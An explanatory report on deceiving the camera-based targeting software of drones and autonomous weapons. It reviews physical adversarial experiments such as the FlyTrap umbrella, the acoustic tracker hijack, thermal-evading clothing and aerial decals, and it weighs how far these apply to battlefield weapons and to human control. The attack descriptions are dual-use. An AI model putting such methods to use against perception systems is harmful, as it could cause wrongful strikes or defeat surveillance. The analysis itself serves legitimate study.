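# Deceiving autonomous targeting systems, and what it means for human control of weapons

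## What is autonomous targeting, and what does it mean to deceive it?

Autonomous targeting is the use of sensors and software to find and attack targets with little or no human action. Armed forces have long had narrow forms of it. A naval mine explodes when a ship comes near, without anyone choosing which ship. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them, was arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's current definition, according to Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026). More recently, armed forces have paired cheap drones with cameras and image-recognition software. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a small share of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year, according to Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision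 and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025).

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human carrying out those steps. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), provisionally settled on nearly the same description in its *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft of possible rules. The draft counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

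Many drones with image recognition fall short of this definition, but like autonomous weapons they have a *perception system*, meaning the sensors and software that turn a scene into detected, labelled and tracked objects. Deceiving autonomous targeting means presenting the sensors with something that leads this system to a wrong result. The deceiver doesn't need to touch the weapon or break into its software, because the false information enters through the sensors.

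### From the scene to the strike

Imagine a drone with a camera above a road, and a truck on the road.

In the sensing step, the camera turns light into a grid of numbers many times a second. (An infrared camera does the same with heat, and a radar works from echoes.) The software receives only this grid, which contains nothing about whose road this is or who used it an hour ago. A person watching the video link sees much the same picture, often degraded by compression and interference, but can add what they know about the place.

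Detection software then marks the parts of the picture that probably contain an object. It passes on a list of boxes, each with a position and a size, which the operator's screen may show over the video. If the software puts no box around the truck, the later software steps don't process it. A person could still spot the truck if they have the video and are looking at the right part of it.

Classification gives each box a label, such as "truck" or "tank", and a score. Many programs detect and classify in a single pass. The operator may see the label and perhaps the score, but rarely a reason for either. Bondar puts the average recognition range in combat at about 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, and at up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At such distances a vehicle may occupy only a small patch of the picture, which can make the label difficult to check by eye.

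Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next, so the software treats the truck in this frame as the same truck that appeared in the last one. A common design keeps a reference picture of the target and searches each new frame for the best match. Some region of the frame always matches best, even after the target has disappeared, so the box can settle on the wrong object. The box moves smoothly across the screen whether it is following the target or something else.

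Either a person gives the order to attack, or software compares the object with a *target profile*. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses this term for a generalized description of a kind of target by its shape, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. If the object fits the profile, the software passes on a target and a command to attack. A person who has to approve that command may have a few seconds of video and a label to judge by.

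Guidance steers the weapon to the object and relies on the tracker until impact. The radio link most often matters, and most often fails, during this stage, so the operator may see a broken picture or none. Armed forces want to automate this stage because more strikes succeed when they do. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation, including the last stretch to the target, raised the share of successful drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

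Each step passes on less information than it received. By the time a person or machine decides to attack, the system has reduced the image of a whole street to a box, a label and a number, and a wrong label looks the same as a correct one. David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, noted in an essay for IEEE Spectrum that some systems do part of the analysis on the sensor itself and forward only what looks unusual, so they may not keep the image a person would need to recognize a deception.

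### Who chooses the target

In much current practice, a person chooses the target and the machine follows it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Russian and Ukrainian drones that store an image of a target, lock on to it while it moves, and keep homing after they lose the link to the operator. In mid-2025 these drones could not tell targets apart by themselves. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons likewise excludes weapons that merely lock on to a pre-defined target.

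There is less evidence of camera-guided weapons that select their own targets. Tan cites the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit) from February 2025. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. A month later, Bondar judged that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine.

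The line between the two categories is also blurry. The Pentagon counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. Tan raises the case of a commander who sends a swarm of drones after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes ago but that has since scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

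Whether a person or the weapon selects the target matters a good deal for deception. A person who selects a target has looked at it at least once, so an adversary must either fool that person as well or mislead the tracker afterwards. If the weapon makes the selection, it may attack something no one has looked at.

Weapons also differ in how much a person can do once the weapon has a target. A human *in the loop* must approve each attack before it takes place. A human *on the loop* supervises, and the attack goes ahead unless they interrupt it, so they have to notice that something is wrong in time to stop it.

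The same hardware can work either way. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target. The operator is in the loop because of the procedure chosen, and a different procedure could remove them from it. A weapon may also have no supervisor at all, or lose its supervisor when the communications link drops.

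American policy does not require a human to approve every attack, as Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though people often assume it does. The Pentagon's directive requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons. A White House memorandum that became public by July 2026 told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but no revised text appears to have come out by early December. Existing practice is more cautious than the technology would allow. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons are supervised in real time by an operator who can intervene, and most are used only where there are no civilians, with mines the main exception.

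### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

Engineers train a modern classifier to recognise tanks by giving it many labelled pictures rather than a written description of one. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the engineers' labels. The classifier then relies on whatever statistical regularities happened to separate the labels in those pictures. Some are features a person would mention, such as tracks or a turret. Others may be details people ignore, such as bits of texture or a kind of background that often appeared with tanks in the training set. This causes little trouble as long as new pictures resemble the old ones, but the classifier can give an unfamiliar picture a label that no human viewer would.

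The classifier usually gives each label on its list a score, and the scores add up to 1. "Confidence" is a misleading name for these scores. A score of 0.98 for "tank" means that the picture fits "tank" far better than the other labels. It does not mean that 98 out of 100 such pictures show tanks. The list may also have no entry for "none of these", in which case the program still assigns a label when the picture shows something that isn't on the list.

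An *adversarial input* is one that someone has made to exploit this gap between what the classifier computes and what a person perceives. Danks's examples, which date from 2018 or earlier and are now classics, are a program that finds objects in what looks like noise and another that labels a turtle as a rifle. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, whom he cites, put the finding in their paper's subtitle, "High confidence predictions for unrecognizable images".

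Such inputs take effort to make, and Danks grants that they should be rare in everyday life, where nothing is arranged to mislead a camera. He thinks war is different because the enemy has the time and motive to make them, and autonomous machines are most attractive in the places the enemy controls. His remedy is to keep people in or on the loop, since a person would not mistake a turtle for a rifle. But he limits this remedy to cases where a person sees the evidence and has time to look at it, and the later steps of the targeting sequence tend to remove those conditions.

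People are easy to fool in other ways, too. In a study for CSIS, Bondar writes that recognition software can counter decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but only if its makers keep retraining it on fresh data. Her sources include the companies that make the software, so this claim calls for some caution. If she is right, people and machines make partly different mistakes, and each can correct some of the other's. But when they disagree, it isn't obvious from the screen which one to believe.

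A *physical adversarial attack* is a real object or marking, rather than an altered image file, designed to make a machine-learning system misread what its sensor records. It overlaps with the *decoy*, a false target meant to draw an enemy's attention or fire. Unlike a traditional decoy, an adversarial object does not have to look convincing to a human observer.

### Accident, deception, jamming and hacking

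The U.S. Department of Defense uses the term "failure" for everything that can go wrong, including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Which of these has happened matters a great deal to a supervisor, and it helps to sort them by where the problem enters the system.

An *accidental error* is a targeting mistake that nobody intended. For example, a system might misidentify a truck because the sun is low, mud covers half the vehicle, and the training images included no truck of that make. An *induced error* is a targeting mistake that an adversary causes deliberately. This section focuses on errors induced by altering the scene the system observes. The resulting label may be just as wrong as in an accident, but an adversary can choose when and where the error happens and repeat whatever worked.

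*Jamming* uses noise to drown out the radio signals that carry video, control commands or satellite navigation. The loss of information is usually obvious because the picture breaks up or the position disappears. *Hacking* alters the software or its data, and may happen through the supply chain long before the battle. The camera may then record the truck correctly while the program's output is wrong. Spoofing, which feeds a receiver a false signal such as a false GPS position, doesn't fit neatly into either category. It travels by radio like jamming, but the receiver keeps working and produces a wrong result, much as a deceived classifier does. All of these are *countermeasures*, which are measures that reduce the effectiveness of an enemy's weapon or sensor.

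An induced error differs from a malfunction in that nothing has broken. The camera, software and link all work as designed, a self-test finds no fault, and the operator sees a clear picture with a wrong label on it. The only sign of trouble is that the label does not match the scene, and somebody has to be looking at the scene to notice.

Jamming is indirectly relevant to deceiving autonomous targeting systems. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine pursued machine vision largely because Russian electronic warfare kept cutting drones off from their operators. A drone that can finish its attack without a link is a sensible answer to jamming, but its operator can't see what it is following once the link is cut.

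### What deception can lead to

Often the only result is a loss to the attacker, whose weapon flies past a real vehicle that its software failed to detect or is wasted on a dummy. A deceived drone can also be captured or crash. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated both outcomes with commercial drones.

The more serious result is a strike on the wrong target. The U.S. Department of Defense calls this an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The ICRC gives an example that involves no deception, in which a weapon is programmed to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, in an area where civilians are fleeing in trucks of the same shape. An adversary who can change how the software classifies a truck could cause the same outcome, and may or may not care who is inside.

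Three basic rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, apply to targeting. *Distinction* requires the parties to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

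The ICRC insists that people must make these judgments, and that with an autonomous weapon they must make them by the time it is activated, for every strike that might follow. *Meaningful human control* is the requirement that people understand and influence an attack enough to be responsible for it. The phrase has no agreed definition, and theories of it differ over how much understanding is enough. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* calls for the user to sufficiently understand the weapon and its operating environment. Even a commander who understands the weapon can be wrong about what it is about to hit if an enemy has altered that environment to deceive its camera.

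## What have physical experiments shown about deceiving trackers and detectors?

Researchers began testing image-recognition software with real objects in the 2010s. It wasn't clear at first whether the effects they had seen in image files would also occur with physical objects. The software receives an altered file exactly as it was made, but a camera sees a real object from changing distances and angles and in changing light. In 2017 Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth argued in "No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles" that these changes would make most attacks on self-driving cars fail. Five months later, three of the four released "Adversarial examples that fool detectors".

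The best-known demonstrations came in 2018. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok 3D-printed the turtle that Danks mentions, which fooled a classifier from many viewpoints. Eykholt and colleagues altered road signs so that a classifier misread them at various distances and angles. In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a patch that hid a person from a detector. All three teams had a copy of the program they were attacking, and they counted a wrong or missing label as success. No vehicle or drone acted on the labels, so the experiments couldn't show how one would have responded.

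Detection from the air is a different problem, because the objects are small and their size in the picture depends on the camera's height. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) review the early work, most of which used stored images. In work on images of aircraft, a patch of one fixed size did not suit both small and large planes. Den Hollander and colleagues (2020) found that their patches worked less well as the camera moved away.

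Du and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested the attack on three real cars, filming them from above in a car park and on a side street, with and without printed patches. They had full access to the detector and measured success by how much its score for each car fell. The average fall ranged from about 25 to 80 percent. The same white car, parked in the sun, lost about 70 percent of its score on the street but only 25 percent in the car park. A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the threshold at which the software reports one. The team couldn't test every combination of light and movement, partly because flights needed civil aviation approval.

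### The FlyTrap experiments

All these experiments measured only the label or the score. Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied what a deceived drone would do. They presented the results under the name FlyTrap at a security conference in San Diego in February 2026.

The FlyTrap experiments tested drones that follow a person automatically. The user selects someone on the screen, and the drone follows that person at a constant distance. People use the function to film themselves, and some American police departments use it to follow suspects. In the experiments, the person the drone was following opened an umbrella with a printed design.

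Bell (2026), writing for a general audience in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, explains that the tracking software mistakes the image on the umbrella for a person moving away, although the person is standing still. The drone flies forward to restore the distance. The error continues as the drone approaches, so the drone keeps coming until someone can catch it with a net or it crashes. The drone's flight controller works properly throughout, but it is responding to the tracking software's error.

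Earlier attacks on trackers mostly made them lose the target, which an operator can fix by selecting it again. If an attack instead draws the drone within reach, the drone may be lost permanently, and its flight logs may identify the pilot. Xie and colleagues point out that the person with the umbrella could be a criminal evading the police or a victim trying to stop a stalker.

#### Tests on video and with a hand-carried drone

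Security researchers call a test *white-box* if the attacker has the program and can calculate how it will respond to any picture. In a *black-box* test, the attacker can't look inside the program and has to prepare the attack on another program or by trial and error. Xie and colleagues ran both kinds of test, and their success rates mean different things in each.

The FlyTrap team first ran white-box tests on video. They digitally inserted the umbrella into recordings of four people at several outdoor sites and ran four tracking programs on the results. The reported score averages over lenient and strict definitions of success, so it isn't the probability of catching a drone. Even a score of 50 percent can correspond to the drone following at half the distance. FlyTrap averaged 53.6 percent on people and places the team had prepared it for, compared with 36.0 percent for a simple comparison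 image. With an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar place, FlyTrap averaged 34.0 percent and the comparison image 12.6 percent.

The 100 percent success rate reported in the paper comes from a physical test in which an operator carried the drone by hand rather than flying it, for safety and to make the distances easier to measure. The team built the drone themselves and gave it the same four tracking programs. Once the umbrella was open, the operator walked forward until the software registered the original following distance again.

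Xie and colleagues call this a *closed-loop* test because each movement changes the camera's view, which determines the next movement. The test approximates the loop between camera and controls fairly well, but a person who walks forward and stops at the right moment can't reproduce wind, momentum or a flight controller's reaction to sudden changes.

The starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres. Success meant that the drone ended up within 9 metres (near enough for a net gun), within 6 metres (near enough for certain attacks on the drone's sensors) or within half a metre (a crash). A drone that starts at 6 metres already meets the first two conditions, so the half-metre results are more informative. The basic version of FlyTrap never caused a crash with any of the four programs. An improved version caused one in every trial with the two programs the team tested it on.

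#### Flights with commercial drones

Only three commercial drones flew autonomously. The team tested them without access to their software, and each made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

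The dashes mark conditions that the drone's normal following distance already satisfies. The Mini 4 Pro had to come only 3 metres closer to count as within net range. In a separate demonstration, the team caught one with a net gun. A screenshot from another flight shows the drone 5.3 metres up, moving forward at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5, which is fast for an approach to a person on the ground.

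The two smaller drones normally fly so close to the user that a modest error can cause a collision. Xie and colleagues also suspect that these drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's check on tracking results, but they couldn't inspect the software to confirm this.

Ten flights per drone is a small sample. Six successes in ten flights are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The published rates also don't include flights with an ordinary umbrella, which would have shown how often these drones come too close anyway. Instead, the team used screen recordings from the Mini 4 Pro's controller to confirm that the tracking error had caused the approach. The flights are therefore good evidence that products on sale have the vulnerability, but rather weak evidence of how often an attack would work.

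However, only one of the team's umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the attack carries over poorly to software they don't have, and that manufacturers' own additions can change how a drone reacts. They also prepared the attack mainly on close-range footage. Phone camera recordings suggested that it might work at up to 30 or 40 metres, but the flights with commercial drones started at 12 metres or less.

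Bell writes that the attack can work in varied weather and lighting. The main experiments varied the people, places and distances, so they offer little support for the claim about weather.

The team also surveyed 200 people in the United States online about the umbrellas. Most (78.6 percent) saw nothing abnormal in someone using an umbrella on a dry day, and 5.9 percent found the FlyTrap design suspicious. Because the respondents weren't watching a drone's video for signs of trouble, the survey is better evidence of how passers-by would react than of how operators would.

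Before publishing, Xie and colleagues reported the vulnerability to the manufacturers, DJI and HoverAir. Bell doesn't mention a response from either company. Xie told Bell that the police and other security services should reconsider using such drones if it is this easy to take control of them.

### How much does access to the model matter?

Differences in access may not fully explain why the white-box tests reached 100 percent and the commercial flights 0 to 80 percent. The two sets of tests also used different drones and distances, and in one set a person carried the drone.

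The video tests allow a cleaner comparison because the team could prepare an umbrella for one tracking program and then try it on the others. The improved version of FlyTrap scored 53.6 percent against the programs it was made for but averaged only 4.0 percent on the others. The basic version fell from 33.9 percent to 13.1 percent. Both versions lost most of their effect on programs they weren't made for, and the improved version lost more.

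Yet one umbrella worked on three products whose software the team had never seen. The average over many combinations can be low even when one combination works well, and an attacker needs only one. If the product is on sale, the attacker can also find out in advance which one works. Xie and colleagues argue that poor transfer isn't a major concern because an attacker can buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it. That seems right for a drone sold in shops but is less obvious for a weapon.

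The term "black-box" can therefore cover attackers with very different amounts of knowledge. It means only that they cannot see inside the program. They may still own an identical machine, or know exactly when and where the target drone will fly.

### A tracker that switches to another person

FlyTrap leaves the drone following the right person at the wrong distance. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) made a drone follow a different person by using sound to disturb its stabilised camera mount. It falls outside the definition of a physical adversarial attack because it doesn't use an object in the scene.

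Its outcome still matters a great deal in targeting, because the tracker settles on a person whom nobody selected.

In simulations with five tracking programs, the attack disrupted 93.6 percent of trials. The tracker switched to the other person in 75.0 percent and lost its target in 18.6 percent. Programs designed to hold on to a target under difficult conditions gave little protection. After the disturbance, they often kept tracking but followed the wrong person, whereas a simpler program would have lost the target and stopped.

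Li and colleagues report an overall success rate of 95.5 percent in their real-world tests. They count a lost target as a success, and the figure averages eleven sets of trials, ten of which used a drone on a bench. In the remaining set, a commercial drone hovered at about 5 metres and used its own built-in tracker. The tracker switched to the other person in 60 percent of trials, and either switched or lost its target in 80 percent.

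In the flight test, the attackers treated the tracking software as a black box, but they had big advantages. They had studied an identical camera mount and fixed a device to the drone before it took off. A loudspeaker worked without contact, but only on the bench and at close range. The tests involved just two pedestrians, and Li and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could reliably steer the tracker to a particular person in a crowd.

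The tracker's confidence score stayed about the same before and after a switch, so an operator couldn't have relied on it for a warning. But the camera view swung by no more than about 30 degrees on average in successful trials, which an attentive operator might have noticed. Li and colleagues informed the manufacturer and withheld the product's name at its request.

### Clothing that hides people from two kinds of camera

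A tracker starts with a target that someone has already picked, but a detector has to find the target first. Several recent tests on detectors have used clothing and thermal cameras. A thermal camera might find people whom an ordinary camera misses.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tested this with five volunteers. The researchers filmed them with visible-light and thermal cameras, indoors and outdoors, from all sides and at 2 to 15 metres. They then ran 5,220 pairs of images through detectors they had full access to, including some that combine input from both cameras. The detectors missed people in the special clothing 61.2 to 79.2 percent of the time, and people in ordinary clothes 9.4 to 19.6 percent of the time. Random patterns made hardly any difference, so the effect came from the particular design.

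A "miss" here includes cases where the detector found the person but gave a confidence below 0.6. A system with a lower threshold would have missed fewer people but raised more false alarms.

In simulation, the clothing worked at least 98.8 percent of the time, and the detectors missed almost nobody in ordinary clothes. In the physical test, the clothing hid fewer people, and the detectors missed more people in ordinary clothes. Both differences make the clothing's real advantage smaller than its simulated one, although it is still large.

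In simulation, success rates also varied widely when the researchers designed the clothing without access to the target detector. Clothing designed for one detector worked on another in as few as 0.4 percent of cases. A version designed to work across detectors succeeded in 76.4 to 99.0 percent of cases on four detectors that the researchers had not used to design it. These results suggest that poor transfer is not a fixed property of such attacks.

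Two other clothing studies report similar results. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports success rates of about 80 percent indoors and 77 percent outdoors in physical tests against YOLOv9, a widely used detector. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes tests in rooms, shopping malls and streets, in which detectors missed the wearers but found the people around them, which shows that the detectors were working at the time. These tests show that the effect occurs, but a handful of scenes is too few to establish how often.

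### Printed decals that made no difference

The evidence is more mixed for vehicles seen from above. Shrestha and colleagues had full access to two programs when designing printed decals to deceive them, and tested the decals mostly in simulation. Against one program, the decals' success rate fell from 69.1 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6 percent at 50 to 63 metres. It fell to zero when the camera was angled more than 60 degrees from the vertical.

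For the physical test, the researchers put decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without the decals. The camera distances corresponded to heights of about 12 to 49 metres for full-size vehicles. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the range of heights the researchers had simulated, the decals never stopped the detector from finding the vehicle. They did so only once, in a photograph taken from closer up.

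Shrestha and colleagues say that these 21 failures in a row don't refute the simulation. The test was too small to distinguish a weak effect from none. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1 percent, and at that rate such a run of failures would still occur about one time in fifteen. Rates above 13.3 percent are unlikely, because even at 13.3 percent the chance of 21 straight failures is only about 5 percent (0.867 to the power of 21).

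Hartnett and colleagues had earlier tested printed patches against overhead detectors and also concluded that the attack was much harder than previous work suggested. But Du and colleagues had seen large drops in score with real cars. The studies used different detectors, designs and distances, and it isn't clear which result is more typical.

Shrestha and colleagues also compared their decals with plain ones of the same size, because covering part of a vehicle could itself affect detection. In the simulated tests on detectors, the presence of a decal, whatever its design, accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success. With one detector, their decal succeeded in 5.3 percent of cases and the plain one in 4.9 percent.

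Dramatic pictures of such attacks can also mislead because the design may have been fitted to that one image. When the team fitted a separate design to each of 24 simulated images, all 24 attacks succeeded, but a single printable design for all vehicles succeeded in only 41.7 percent of the same images. The lower figure is more realistic, because someone who places a real object in front of an unfamiliar camera can't know in advance which picture it will take.

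## How far do the experiments apply to weapons?

The experiments with patches, clothing and umbrellas did not involve weapons. The FlyTrap team flew commercially available drones, and most of the detector studies used programs that the researchers could inspect. The results apply to weapons only if weapons use similar software, that software makes similar mistakes, and an enemy can exploit those mistakes in battle without access to the program.

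One reason to take the results seriously is that the problem comes from the way classifiers learn, so a military budget doesn't remove it. Another is that war gives opponents a strong motive to look for mistakes. A sceptic can answer that the most striking results came at close range, in scenes the researchers chose, and with full access to the software. A weapon approaches faster and from further away, may carry more than one sensor, and runs software that its maker keeps secret. How much these differences matter depends partly on what armed forces use, and much more of that is public now than in early 2025.

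### What weapons share with consumer drones

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that the gap between civilian and military applications is unusually small for modern AI. Many of the military systems they list rely on models and tools from civilian research.

The parts inside captured weapons are consistent with this. According to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), Russia uses the same small civilian computer, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, in several types of strike drone and in an air-launched missile. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets (Ruberry, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026). Keeping a drone on a target that an operator has picked takes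 less computing power, about that of a hobbyist's credit-card-sized computer, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a November 2026 Ukrainian study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. Finding and classifying targets takes something more like the Jetson.

Two drones with the same Jetson module may still run different software, since the Jetson runs whatever its owner loads, and their detectors may have been trained on quite different pictures. The shared hardware makes it likely that these weapons have the same general kind of weakness as consumer drones, but it is very weak evidence about whether an object that fools one program would fool another.

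### Machine vision on drones in Ukraine

Until August 2026, armed forces in the war used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times in 2026 said it leaves the final decision to strike to a human.

That human may have little information to judge by. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), an October 2026 Radio Svoboda report, Martyshchenko quotes a Ukrainian who praised software that picks out a target from a kilometre away and draws a box around it when the operator may not see the target at all.

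Both sides are also testing drones that choose their own targets. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country is testing them in Crimea, and Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests as of August. The best-documented Russian case is an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a small drone heading for a petrol station killed three people. Ukrainian investigators believe that its operators programmed it to fly there and that it then picked an object to hit on its own, probably the propane tanks. They note that the drones in this series of attacks had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. This drone was one of a group of about six that sent no radio signals, and its code showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognize.

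In March 2025 Bondar still saw no full autonomy on the battlefield in Ukraine, so this would be a real change. But the evidence comes from one side in the war. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in their article. That drone may not have hit its selected target. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, it crashed into a wall and its debris killed the three civilians. None of these accounts suggests that anyone had deceived the drone.

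The newest reports are harder to interpret. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that had an "autonomous guidance system". The phrase can refer to navigating without satellites as well as to choosing a target. Kryzhanivska also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks that Russia is flying jet-powered drones over Kyiv in daylight partly to calibrate their optical guidance on a real city. No public Russian document supports his interpretation.

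### An enemy without the software

The strongest reason to doubt that the experiments apply to weapons seems to be that targeting software is secret. In the FlyTrap video tests, the attack lost most of its effect on programs it wasn't made for, and someone trying to deceive an enemy's drone can't simply buy one to find out which program it uses.

An army can recover an enemy weapon from the field and examine it. Some of the drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Militarnyi reports that the computer Ukrainian specialists examined had no encryption, so they could look at its stored pictures of the terrain and at its software. That access is much closer to the white-box conditions of the laboratory. Other captured weapons may reveal less, depending on their security and on how often the maker changes the software. Encryption would have prevented this inspection,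 and if the maker retrains the software, knowledge of one version may be useless a few weeks later.

An enemy may also be able to deceive a system without the program. The usual example comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was testing a system for spotting people who approach a squad of soldiers. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives the details from the book. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system so that its engineers could collect training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the system's robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a small fir tree he was carrying.

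Scharre attributes the result to *distributional shift*, which occurs when a program has to interpret data unlike the data it was trained on. The system had learned what walking people look like, and the Marines deceived it by changing their appearance, without doing any calculations or seeing the code.

The eight participants had an unusual advantage, because they had spent six days supplying the training data and could guess what was missing from it. The story is Root's recollection of a single day rather than a published result, and the robot wasn't a weapon. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test didn't indicate what AI could do in 2023, and image recognition has improved a great deal since then. Still, the test suggests that keeping a program secret gives some protection against a design calculated to fool it, but much less against a scene its makers didn't think of.

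The two kinds of deception probably have different results. An object may escape detection just by looking unfamiliar. Making a weapon attack a particular wrong object is harder, because the detector has to give that object a specific false label, and the Marines' success is not evidence that an enemy could make this happen.

### Distance, speed and weather

Distance is one reason to doubt that the results apply to weapons. The FlyTrap flights started at 12 metres or less, and the clothing tests went no further than 15 metres, but Bondar puts the average recognition range in combat at about a kilometre. An object a kilometre away is a hundredth as wide in the picture as it is at 10 metres, so most printed detail disappears. The decals that Shrestha and colleagues simulated had already lost nearly all their effect at heights of 50 to 63 metres. Nobody has published a test of a physical adversarial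 attack in conditions similar to a long-range approach.

The effect of speed is harder to judge. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers its last kilometre in about 33 seconds. In that time, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would record about 1,000 of them, and the target would look larger as the drone approached. If the software keeps classifying the object, it has many chances to correct an early mistake, and a deception has to work at changing distances and angles. But a tracker that only follows the region it has locked on to doesn't check again what the object is, so an early mistake can last until impact, and the drone's speed leaves a supervisor little time to intervene.

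Rain and fog can spoil a deception by hiding a printed design along with the vehicle under it. They also cause errors when no enemy is interfering. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, one American system for identifying objects was roughly 60 percent accurate overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the system's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The data are old for this technology, but when a system often makes mistakes on its own, it is hard to tell when an enemy has caused one.

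### Is military software more robust?

A weapon's software isn't necessarily better than a camera drone's, because pictures of military targets for training it can be hard to get. The makers of self-driving cars can collect as many pictures of pedestrians as they want, from every side and in every season. Pictures of Russian or Chinese missile launchers are much scarcer and often come from a single kind of sensor.

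*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account of a US Air Force experiment. Simpson was then a senior officer for intelligence and surveillance. An experimental program first used data from a sensor that searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. On the new data, Simpson said, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

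If 90 percent was the program's average score, then its wrong answers, which made up three-quarters of the total, also scored high. They averaged about 87 percent if every correct answer scored 100 percent, and more if the correct answers scored lower. A supervisor who looked only at the scores could hardly have told the wrong answers from the correct ones.

This error was accidental, not induced by an enemy. Simpson gave round figures in a talk, and the account omits how many images the test used and how anyone measured the confidence. Retellings have also exaggerated the story. Military Times writes that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", whereas the original account describes a test with a second sensor. The test is still good evidence that a military program can fail badly, with high confidence scores, after a change that a human analyst would handle easily.

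More testing helps only up to a point. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon whose makers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. If they keep adjusting it until it does well in those tests, it may get worse in places where they never tested it. A United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research report by Arthur Holland Michel, presented in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, similarly argues that the battlefield always varies more than the sample of data engineers use to build and check a system. In an October 2020 video, for instance, an executive at a military sensor company demonstrated software that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but it marked a person in a car park and a tree as identical targets.

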